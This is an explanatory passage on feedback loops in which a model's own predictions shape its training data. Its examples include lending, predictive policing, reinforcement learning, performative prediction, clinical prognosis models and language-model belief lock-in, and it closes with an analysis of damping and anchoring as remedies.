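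Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, show how a limit on risk can have this effect. In their model, a mainstream bank charges a lower interest rate than a subprime bank. Loans to the racial majority and minority earn the same average return, but the mainstream bank overestimates how much returns on loans to the minority vary. The mainstream bank must obey a Value-at-Risk limit, which caps the probability of a loss larger than a set amount.

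In a simplified version with one group, suppose loans return 2 on average with a standard deviation of 3, and the bank may take at most a 5 percent chance of losing more than 5. The true chance is about 1 percent. But if the bank believes the standard deviation is 6, it calculates a 12 percent chance and cannot lend, even though it expects a profit. The risk limit keeps this bank from lending, whereas Rothschild's seller stops experimenting because another trial seems too expensive.

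The subprime bank can lend to the group because its higher interest rate protects it more against losses. But only the bank that makes a loan sees whether it is repaid, so the mainstream bank never corrects its estimate. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that this can continue indefinitely, and that minority borrowers can keep paying more even though the mainstream bank would lend to them if it knew the true risk.

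They propose a temporary subsidy or partial guarantee, just large enough for the bank to stay within its limit. In the simplified example, the bank initially needs a subsidy of about 2.9. As repayments reduce its estimate of the standard deviation from 6 to 5, the subsidy falls to 1.2, and it reaches zero when the estimate falls to about 4.3. The bank can then lend without help, and competition forces the subprime bank to lower its rate.

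How quickly this works depends on how firmly the bank holds its initial belief. In Bouyamourn and Tolbert's updating rule, that belief carries no more weight than a single loan, so in this example a couple of subsidised loans would usually be enough. If it carried the weight of 20 loans, the bank would need about 40. The subsidy is temporary only because Bouyamourn and Tolbert assume that the true risk is within the bank's limit. They offer the model as a possible explanation for why Black and Hispanic borrowers with good credit records were concentrated at high-cost mortgage lenders in the US, but they don't test it on lending data.

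### Predictive policing

Police officers discover crimes only where they patrol, so a program that uses their discoveries to plan patrols partly determines its own data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. Red balls stand for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, the program draws a ball, sends a patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the program's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

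Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first discovery is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next discovery is in A with probability 2/3. After two discoveries, the chances that both were in A, that both were in B and that one was in each are all 1/3. As the urn grows, every possible split remains equally likely. As with the forecaster who kept every toss, the share of red balls settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

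If the urn starts with more balls, the final share stays closer to the starting one. The final share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. In the drug crime records that Ensign and colleagues used for Oakland, California, the two areas with the most incidents had 609 and 379. If the urn started with these numbers of balls and crime was equally common in both areas, the first area's share would probably settle within 3 points of 62 percent. The program would preserve the imbalance in the old records however many patrols it sent.

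The urn behaves differently when crime rates are unequal. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols discover a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B's share of patrols is certain to approach 100 percent, although allocating patrols in proportion to crime rates would give B only 52 percent. Patrols of B find slightly more crime per visit, which leads to more visits to B and therefore more discoveries there.

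The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens, and with rates this close it is extremely slow. On average, the number of balls for A grows by 10 percent in the time that B's grows by 11 percent. Halving the ratio of A's balls to B's therefore requires B's to multiply by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, with one patrol a day, this would take nearly 8,000 years. The effect was much faster in the Oakland simulations, where the crime rates differed more and patrols found several crimes a day. They also removed 1 percent of the balls daily to imitate a program that relies on recent records. Within 1,000 simulated days, the busier area was receiving nearly all the patrols, although estimated drug use there justified 57 percent.

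### Correcting the urn

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by discarding some of the discoveries. After each discovery, the program draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. If x is A's share of the balls, and a and b are the probabilities of discovering a crime on a visit to A or B, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are

for A: x × a × (1 − x)

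for B: (1 − x) × b × x.

Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio a to b, whatever the current split. The share of red balls tends to a/(a + b), which is A's true share of crime. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the program keeps 10 percent of the discoveries there and 90 percent of those in B, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. Survey statisticians make the same correction by weighting each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being in the sample, a method called Horvitz–Thompson estimation.

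This correction works only if both districts receive some patrols. The less often patrols visit either district, the more discoveries the program discards and the more slowly it learns. The correction wouldn't help a lender that refuses an entire group, because there would be no repayments from that group to reweight.

Residents' reports provide data from districts without patrols, which prevents any district with reports from losing all its patrols. But they don't bring the split to the true value if the program also uses uncorrected discoveries. Let w be the weight given to reports and 1 − w the weight given to discoveries, and suppose both reflect the true crime rates. A's final share then satisfies

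x = a[(1 − w)x + w] / {(1 − w)[xa + (1 − x)b] + w(a + b)}.

With the estimated crime rates for the two Oakland areas, the busier area gets 100 percent of patrols if w is 0, 78 percent if w is 0.1 and 60 percent if w is 0.5. It reaches its true share of 57 percent only if w is 1, when the program ignores discoveries. Discarding discoveries in the way described above, while keeping all the reports, restores the true share for any value of w.

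Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol, a commercial program used by police in Los Angeles and other cities, in simulation. They ran 300 one-year simulations, retraining the program on the latest 180 days of records. The predicted split varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the true one. When they filtered the discoveries before giving them to the program, its predictions still fluctuated, but around the true split.

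These simulations show that the loop can occur and that filtering can correct it under the assumed conditions, but not how much the loop affected patrols in cities that used such software. They assume that discoveries and reports both reflect the true crime rates. If residents of one district report fewer of the crimes they experience, or officers in one district overlook more, the correction may settle on the wrong split of patrols between districts.

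### When acting on a mistake does not correct it

The lender's overestimates correct themselves because a loan to a bad risk reveals the true outcome. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback and show that a common form of reinforcement learning can lack it. In Q-learning, a program estimates the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total reward that it can expect afterwards. After an action, it moves its estimate towards the target

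immediate reward + γ × highest estimated value in the next situation,

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Only the immediate reward is an observation. The rest of the target is another of the program's own estimates, and if that is wrong, repeating the action won't correct the error.

The program may eventually correct the later estimate by observing what happens next. But a neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so training on one can change the estimates for others. For example, suppose situation 1 always leads to situation 2, after which the task ends. Neither gives any reward, so both values are 0. The program estimates them as v and 2v and can adjust v, so v = 0 would make both estimates exactly right.

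Suppose v is currently 1 and γ is 0.9. The target for situation 1 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the target for situation 2 is 0. If both situations appear equally often in the training data, the least-squares fit reduces v to 0.36, and further rounds bring it towards 0. If 90 percent of the data come from situation 1, the fit raises v to about 1.25, and the error grows every round. The true value, v = 0, is a fixed point in both cases, but it is unstable in the second.

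Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of problem in small test tasks with a neural network. They gave it every possible transition between situations, so missing data couldn't be the cause, and varied only how often each appeared in training. When the frequencies followed the program's own behaviour, the error in its estimates fell at first but levelled off well above zero, even though the network could represent the correct values. During long periods of training, errors tended to grow most in the situations the program visited most often.

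In a branching task, every attempt passes through the first situation, but each final situation appears in only some attempts. The final situations give the real rewards, so their values must be right before the earlier values can be. Training mostly on early situations spreads wrong values and, because the values share weights, can undo corrections to the later ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that in some such tasks, the number of training rounds needed to find the correct values grows exponentially with the number of steps, if the program finds them at all.

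DisCor, a proposed remedy, estimates how wrong each target is likely to be and gives more weight to transitions with reliable targets. In effect, it trains on the end of a task first and works backwards. On a set of simulated robot tasks, it reached a final success rate 50 percent higher than a standard method's.

### When varied cases make experiments unnecessary

Differences between applicants can let a lender correct its model without experiments. Suppose the lender scores applicants by their monthly income in thousands and lends to those who score at least 5, but wrongly deducts 3 points from members of one group. Members who earn at least 8,000 a month still get loans, and they repay as often as other borrowers with the same income. Refitting on their repayments reduces the deduction, so more members of the group get loans. If no member earns that much, the lender has no repayment data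 from the group and the deduction remains.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give a condition, covariate diversity, under which a greedy algorithm needs no experiments. It applies to a choice between two actions whose rewards depend linearly on X, the list of each case's features. For every possible list of weights u, the cases where the weighted sum X·u is at least 0 must vary by some minimum amount in every direction. Each action then receives cases varied enough to reveal how its reward depends on every feature, however wrong the algorithm's current estimates are.

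This condition is demanding because it rules out any possible belief that would send every case to the same action. In the lending example, a large enough deduction would exclude the whole group, which violates the condition. The example also relies on income predicting repayment in the same way for everyone, so that the lender can learn about the rest from high earners. If the lender knows only that similar applicants repay at similar rates, variety among applicants usually isn't enough. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy algorithm fails in almost all versions of that problem.

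Greedy algorithms often do well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a study of 524 public data sets in which the greedy algorithm had a lower loss than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400. But a low loss on most data sets doesn't rule out a permanent error on the others, and a user may not know in advance which kind of data they have.

Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts without experimenting and checks whether each action has been tried on varied enough cases for its estimates to improve at the expected rate. If not, the algorithm switches to a standard method that experiments deliberately. They prove that its total loss grows as slowly as it would under the standard methods, even when covariate diversity fails. The test also shows which action lacks data, so a hospital, for example, could decide whether to try that treatment on randomly chosen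 patients or stop using it.

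## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, whereas charging a high interest rate can change whether the borrower repays. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that influence the outcomes they predict performative. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise rather than describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

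Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, and call D, which gives the data that arise under each model, the distribution map. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Retraining looks for something else. It is the refitting loop in the form that Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation:

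θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

Each refit treats the latest data as given, although using the new model will change the data. A performatively stable point is a fixed point of this loop, where refitting on the resulting data returns the same model.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, recast here as lending, a lender has two equally large groups of borrowers, of whom 70 and 30 percent would repay if predictions had no effect. The lender predicts repayment of 50 + d percent for the first group and 50 − d percent for the second, and sets interest rates accordingly. These interest rates raise repayment in the first group by d/5 percentage points and lower it in the second by the same amount. If the lender starts by predicting 70 and 30 percent, it observes 74 and 26. After refitting to those results, it observes 74.8 and 25.2. With repeated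 refitting, the predictions approach 75 and 25 percent, where they match the outcomes exactly.

But if the lender measures its loss by squared error, counting a repayment as 1 and a default as 0, the best predictions are about 83 and 17 percent. Actual repayment is then about 77 and 23 percent, so the predictions are wrong by nearly 7 points, but the average loss falls from 0.188 to 0.183. The loss falls because more extreme predictions make the outcomes more lopsided, which makes them easier to predict. The lender lowers its loss by pushing more of the second group into default, so "optimal" here means best by the lender's measure, not best for the borrowers.

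### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Their condition uses three numbers:

ε < γ/β.

The first, ε, is the sensitivity of the data. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart, where the distance between distributions is the least average distance you would have to move the data points to turn one into the other. The second, β, measures smoothness: moving a data point or the parameters by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. The third, γ, measures how strongly the loss curves upwards, a property called strong convexity. As θ moves by one unit, the slope changes by at least γ. (None of these has the meaning that β or γ had in earlier examples.)

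To see where the condition comes from, refit once from each of two models that are d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given θ the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Since each slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, the two minima can be at most

(εβ/γ) × d

apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every refit brings the two models closer by at least that factor. All starting points therefore lead to the same stable point. For half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the limit on ε is 1, the same limit that applied to the video site's influence on watch time.

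*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that in some problems the gap shrinks no faster than this factor. It also proves, under somewhat different assumptions, that fitting to the average of the last two rounds' data can make retraining converge in some cases where fitting only to the latest data wouldn't. Averaging does not change the set of stable points.

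Without such conditions, there may be no stable point. Suppose a traffic app predicts the probability that a road will be clear. If it predicts at least one-half, drivers crowd onto the road and it jams. Otherwise, the road stays clear. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Under squared error, the app does best by always predicting one-half, which is wrong by one-half every time. The sensitivity here is unlimited because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the outcome. Weak influence can also cause alternation if the loss isn't strongly convex. If the loss is θ × y, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the data are y = εθ, each refit jumps to the opposite end of the range, however small ε is.

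The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point, and the sample size their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, in this framework, the data respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed, whereas a borrower whom an earlier model pushed into default may still have a bad credit record.

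### A stable point can be the worst one

Retraining can converge and still end at the worst available model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with a short example. Let the data be z = εθ, and let the loss be

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Minimising the loss for the current data gives the next model, (εβ/γ) × θ. Retraining therefore approaches 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. But putting z = εθ into the loss gives

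PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

If ε is above γ/2β, the bracket is negative, so the risk is highest at 0. If ε is also below γ/β, retraining converges to 0, which maximises the risk it was supposed to minimise.

Suppose, for example, that a bus company runs θ buses, up to ten, to match its forecast of demand. People arrange their lives around the service, so demand settles at 0.8θ. Profit, the negative of the loss, is θ × demand − θ²/2, which corresponds to β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8. With ten buses, demand is 8 and profit is 30. An analyst calculates that if demand stayed at 8, eight buses would earn 32. The company cuts two buses, but demand falls to 6.4 and profit to 19.2. After the next cut, profit is 12.3, and further cuts bring both profit and the number of buses towards zero.

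Judged by the latest data, every cut looked like an improvement. The forecasts also became more accurate, with errors of 2, 1.6 and 1.28 in the first three rounds. Eventually the company correctly forecast that nobody would take a bus, and its records contained nothing about what would happen if it ran ten buses. Like the seller's wrong belief about price B, the company's mistake was about an option it no longer tried.

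Perdomo and colleagues have a partial answer to such examples. They prove that every stable point lies within

2Lε/γ

of every performative optimum, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If the model has little influence on its data, the two are close together, and retraining gives a nearly optimal model. Their lending example fits this, since the influence was modest and so was the extra loss.

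For the bus company, however, L is 10, so the bound is 16. The numbers of buses it can run differ by at most ten, so the bound rules out nothing. Miller and colleagues show that this always happens in their example once ε exceeds γ/2β. They prove that below that threshold, and under an extra condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum and a developer can minimise the risk directly. For some kinds of response, such as a shift of the data in proportion to θ, the risk can be convex even when the influence is strong.

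Unlike retraining, minimising it directly requires knowing how the world responds. Miller and colleagues propose deploying different models, estimating the distribution map from the results, and then choosing the best model according to that estimate. The bus company could vary its service for a few seasons, find that demand is about 0.8θ, and keep all ten buses. You can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that showing it is optimal means comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce.

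### Prognoses that change treatment

Doctors use prognoses to decide whom to treat, so a prognosis can affect whether a patient recovers. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited and kept it for those who don't.

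Suppose that 70 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and that 40 percent of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20 percent without. The usual test of a model that predicts survival is its AUC, the probability that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. If the two groups are equally large, withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours raises the AUC from 0.65 to 0.75. The model appears to have improved because more of the patients it marked as likely to die now die.

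A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would expose the problem at first, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for the second group and only 20 percent survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a single deployment, with no retraining. If the hospital refits the model, the prediction drops to 20 percent, the mismatch disappears, and the patients still get no radiotherapy. The refitted forecast is correct for untreated patients. The hospital is wrong to think that treatment wouldn't help them, but its new records contain no evidence against that belief.

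A useful warning can instead make a model look less accurate. Suppose a model finds that some patients have a 30 percent risk of a heart attack and an equal number have a 10 percent risk. Doctors had treated neither group, but now they give the high-risk patients a drug that cuts their risk to 12 percent. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, although treatment based on its predictions has prevented more than half of that group's heart attacks. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

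So the same change in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations for a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
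| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In the table, treatment changes for only one group, so any change in the gap between the groups must come from that group. This assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that doctors previously treated all patients alike. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose even when treatment effects were moderate.

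They also prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. Steady accuracy is therefore a poor goal for a model meant to improve care. Yet they find that guidance from the US and European medicines regulators on monitoring AI after deployment focuses on predictive performance.

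### What retraining does to clinical models

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how a pessimistic forecast can make a retrained model more pessimistic. A hospital uses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model predicts 9 percent for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0 percent. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it.

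Their other example is an alarm for septic shock, which predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the alarm looks false. Retraining on these records could silence it. Suppose certain patients have a 40 percent risk of shock if untreated and 10 percent if treated, and the alarm sounds when the predicted risk is above 25 percent. The model first predicts 40 percent, so doctors treat the patients and 10 percent go into shock. The refitted model predicts 10 percent, so nobody treats them and 40 percent go into shock. The predictions alternate between 40 and 10 percent with no fixed point, as in the traffic example, whereas the ECMO forecast stays at zero once it gets there.

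A false alarm of this kind can result purely from how people evaluate the model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates this by altering the recorded outcomes for a published clinical model. In the simulation, doctors treated some flagged patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, which prevented some of the bad outcomes. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUC fell significantly, though the model and its ability to identify patients at risk hadn't changed.

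Refitting a model after its predictions have changed outcomes can make the model itself worse. Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in two health systems, a study summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). They measured specificity, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that sensitivity was fixed at 90 percent, so the model still flagged nine in ten of the patients who died but raised more false alarms. A likely reason is that patients the first model helped to save now appear in the records as dangerously ill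 people who survived.

Models can also spoil each other's data. In a second scenario, the hospital built a new model to predict deaths after it had already been using one for acute kidney injury, and the new model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When the hospital used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. Vaid describes this as a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* These losses come from simulated responses to the predictions, so they show what retraining could do but don't measure its actual effects in hospitals.

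Vaid's group recommends recording which patients a prediction affected, because most proposed remedies need that information. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses one such remedy, which is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. The model then learns mainly from patients whose doctors didn't see the prediction or treated them despite it. Reweighting fails if every doctor follows the model, as it does for a lender that refuses loans to a whole group.

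Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict what would happen under each treatment. An ECMO model could give doctors two survival estimates to compare, one with the machine and one without. Refusing ECMO would then directly affect only the estimate without it. But fitting both estimates requires data on comparable patients who did and didn't get the treatment, ideally from a randomised trial. Without a trial, it depends on having recorded everything that influenced the doctors' choices. Balcarcel's group and van Amsterdam's both recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to randomly chosen hospitals or care teams and comparing their patients' outcomes with those at the others. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a model may be out of date by the time one ends.

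### The lock-in hypothesis

A language model can influence what its users believe, and its developer may then train the next version on what those users write or prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new measurement, which is right on average but noisy. The people don't talk to each other. Each tells the AI system their estimate and how confident they are, and the AI system combines these reports and tells everyone the result. Confidence here means precision, or one divided by the variance, and it updates as follows:

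person's new confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's last confidence

AI's new confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × sum of people's last confidences.

The trust parameters λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each side discounts the other's claims. Each new estimate is an average of the available estimates, weighted by these discounted confidences.

The mistake is that people treat the AI system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. A person's evidence goes to the AI system, comes back, and counts a second time. Over one such round trip, recycled confidence is multiplied by

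(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if this number is at most 1. If it is greater than 1, the probability of converging to the truth is zero. In 15 simulated runs with the number at 0.9, estimates approached the truth. At 1.1, the estimates in every run settled on a false value.

New measurements keep arriving in both cases, but their share of the evidence shrinks, whereas the coin forecaster's real tosses keep a constant share. With 100 people and trust parameters of 0.2, the multiplier is 4, so after five round trips the first measurements count at least 1,024 times as much as they should, while a new one counts once. Any error in the early measurements becomes permanent, and everybody's confidence in it grows exponentially.

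Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, it requires only trust parameters above 0.1. The low threshold depends on the AI system adding up its users' confidences. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI system's claims more than their own, however many people there were. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. They also mention forces that the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from human data.

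Giving every user a personal model wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. One person and one AI system can lock in a false belief by themselves if their trust in each other is high enough (λ₁λ₂ > 1).

Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop in ordinary language by having GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to the level of trust set in their instructions. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions became much less varied and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. This held across eight runs. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

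This supports the claim that such a loop can make opinions converge, but provides little evidence about whether they converge on something false, because the topics were matters of judgement and the participants received no new evidence during the 200 rounds. The same language model also played every part, so, as in iterated learning, the final opinions may partly reflect the model's own leanings.

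### Evidence from ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through a public website over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad clusters near the root. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster containing both. Larger clusters indicate more varied concepts. Their main test covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

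If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. Diversity should also fall faster after the website switches to a new version, if that version has learned from more recent users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches with available data. Other measures mostly showed the same change at two of the switches and gave mixed results at the third.

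A further test covered the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for date, language and individual user. All six measures indicated lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Several other things could have reduced diversity. People may have moved some tasks between models, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the differences in moral and political topics. The kind of person using the site may have changed, which is why the researchers followed individual users. Their method for detecting a change of trend assumes that outside influences vary smoothly, and a news event or a change to the website close to a switch would violate that assumption. Three switches are too few for such coincidences to average out. A new version may also answer differently, and so prompt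 different follow-up questions, without learning anything from its users' beliefs.

The data also leave out parts of the proposed loop. Qiu and colleagues don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations, and assume only that the conversations resemble the ones it did use. People who disagree can write about the same concepts, so a fall in diversity doesn't show that anyone adopted a false belief. Qiu and colleagues describe the findings as early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

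### Experiments with people

Experiments can establish more clearly whether AI changes people's views. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which people who worked with AI systems became more biased, including work by Glickman and Sharot. They also cite studies in which people's opinions became less varied, including work by Sharma and colleagues on search tools that use language models. Most of this research measures only the influence of AI on people. Testing the whole loop would also require retraining the AI system on data from the people it had influenced, then exposing people to the new version. Qiu and colleagues also object that many of the tasks, such as sorting images into two classes, are unlike ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

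Some randomised trials of recommender systems have found that recommendations entrench users' opinions, but other studies have found the opposite, and systematic reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion. These mixed findings are a reason not to assume the result for chatbots. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters the chatbot answers shown to randomly chosen users. Researchers without access to a company's systems could then measure the effect on what people later write. AI companies could go further, because they can randomise what users see over long periods and also control the next model's training data.

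## Do cautious updates help a model correct itself?

A developer can slow almost any of these loops by making each update smaller, penalising the model for moving away from its starting version, or training only on labels the model is confident about. These forms of caution affect a wrong belief differently. Smaller updates change how fast the belief moves but not where it can settle. A penalty tied to the starting version changes both, and makes part of any error in that version permanent.

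### Moving part of the way

Damping means moving only a fraction η of the way from the current belief to the newly fitted one:

next belief = (1 − η) × current belief + η × fit(D(current belief)).

If η is above zero, the belief stays the same only when the refit equals the current belief. The damped loop therefore has the same fixed points as the original, including the false ones.

Damping can change whether a fixed point is stable. Suppose that near a fixed point, a full update multiplies the gap between the belief and the fixed point by m. A damped update multiplies it by

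1 − η(1 − m).

With η = 0.1, this gives:

| What the loop does | Multiplier, full update | Multiplier, damped update |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoots, with growing swings | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Corrects itself | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Keeps any error, for lack of outside data | 1 | 1 |
| Runs away in one direction | 1.5 | 1.05 |

A small enough η stabilizes any loop that overshoots (in the first row, any η below 0.8). But if m is above 1, the damped multiplier is also above 1 for every positive η. The video site that buries a good video would still move away from its unstable fixed point, though the distance would grow by 5 percent a round instead of 50.

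Damping also slows a loop that was already correcting itself. With 10 percent real tosses, ten full updates cut the coin forecaster's error from 0.20 to 0.070. With η = 0.1, ten updates cut it only to 0.181, and reaching 0.070 takes about 105 rounds. With no real tosses, damping doesn't correct the error, but it slows the random drift caused by small samples, because the variance added in each round is proportional to η². At ten tosses a round, η = 0.1 makes the drift about 100 times slower, but the forecaster still eventually assigns probability 1 to either heads or tails, with the same chance of each as without damping.

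In the majority-vote loop with three samples, if 60 percent of the model's answers start out wrong, the first round raises that share to 64.8 percent without damping and to 60.5 percent with it. The damped model still ends up always wrong.

Damping can even make predictions look settled while the outcomes keep swinging. The septic shock alarm described earlier alternated between predicting 40 and 10 percent, because doctors treated patients only when the predicted risk was above 25 percent. With η = 0.1, its predictions end up alternating between about 24 and 26 percent. These are still on opposite sides of the treatment threshold, so the patients' actual risk still alternates between 40 and 10 percent.

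### Staying near the start

An anchor pulls the model towards a fixed reference, usually its starting version, however many rounds have passed. To see the effect, let α be the share of real tosses, as before, and let κ be the strength of the anchor. In each round, the forecaster chooses the belief b that minimises

α(b − truth)² + (1 − α)(b − current belief)² + κ(b − start)².

The first two terms measure the misfit to the real and simulated tosses, assuming there are very many of both. The minimum is at

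next belief = [α × truth + (1 − α) × current belief + κ × start] / (1 + κ).

At a fixed point, the next belief equals the current one. Solving for it gives

final belief = (α × truth + κ × start) / (α + κ).

With α = κ = 0.1, if the forecaster starts at 0.7 and the truth is 0.5, it ends at 0.6, so half of the original error is permanent. More rounds or tosses don't help unless the real share increases. In general, the anchor preserves a fraction κ/(α + κ) of the starting error. With κ = 0.01 the forecaster ends at about 0.52, and with κ = 1 at about 0.68.

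The anchored loop also settles faster. With α = κ = 0.1, the gap between its estimate and the final value shrinks by 18 percent a round, compared with 10 percent without the anchor. A developer who looked only at how quickly the estimates stopped changing would therefore prefer the anchored loop, even though it settles at the wrong value.

If there are no real tosses, any anchor, however weak, makes the starting belief the only fixed point. A belief moved from 0.7 to 0.71 would stay at 0.71 without the anchor, but with it the belief returns to 0.7, so the anchor has created a stable self-confirming error.

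An anchor still helps when the starting belief is better than the one the loop would drift to. For example, with 1,000 simulated tosses a round and no real ones, the unanchored forecaster eventually becomes certain of heads or tails. With an anchor of κ = 0.1, the belief fluctuates around its starting value with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

An anchor can also limit the damage from bad data. If the record of real tosses is biased, as in the earlier example, and shows 60 percent heads, a forecaster that started at the correct value of 0.5 would drift to 0.6. An anchor with κ = α would stop the drift at 0.55. But with the same anchor, a forecaster that started at 0.7 would stop at 0.65, which is farther from the correct value than the 0.6 it would have reached without one. A developer can't determine from the simulated tosses which of these situations applies.

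### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually keeps the model close to a reference model by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Suppose one answer to a question earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the rewarded answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

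For the models rewarded for their own majority answer, the reference was always the latest model, so this multiplication happened again in every round, and an answer that started with probability 0.60 eventually approached 1. If the reference is fixed at the starting model and β = 1, the probability rises to 0.80 and stays there. So a penalty limits how far the answer's probability can move only if its reference is fixed. If the reference is updated each round, the penalty just slows the change.

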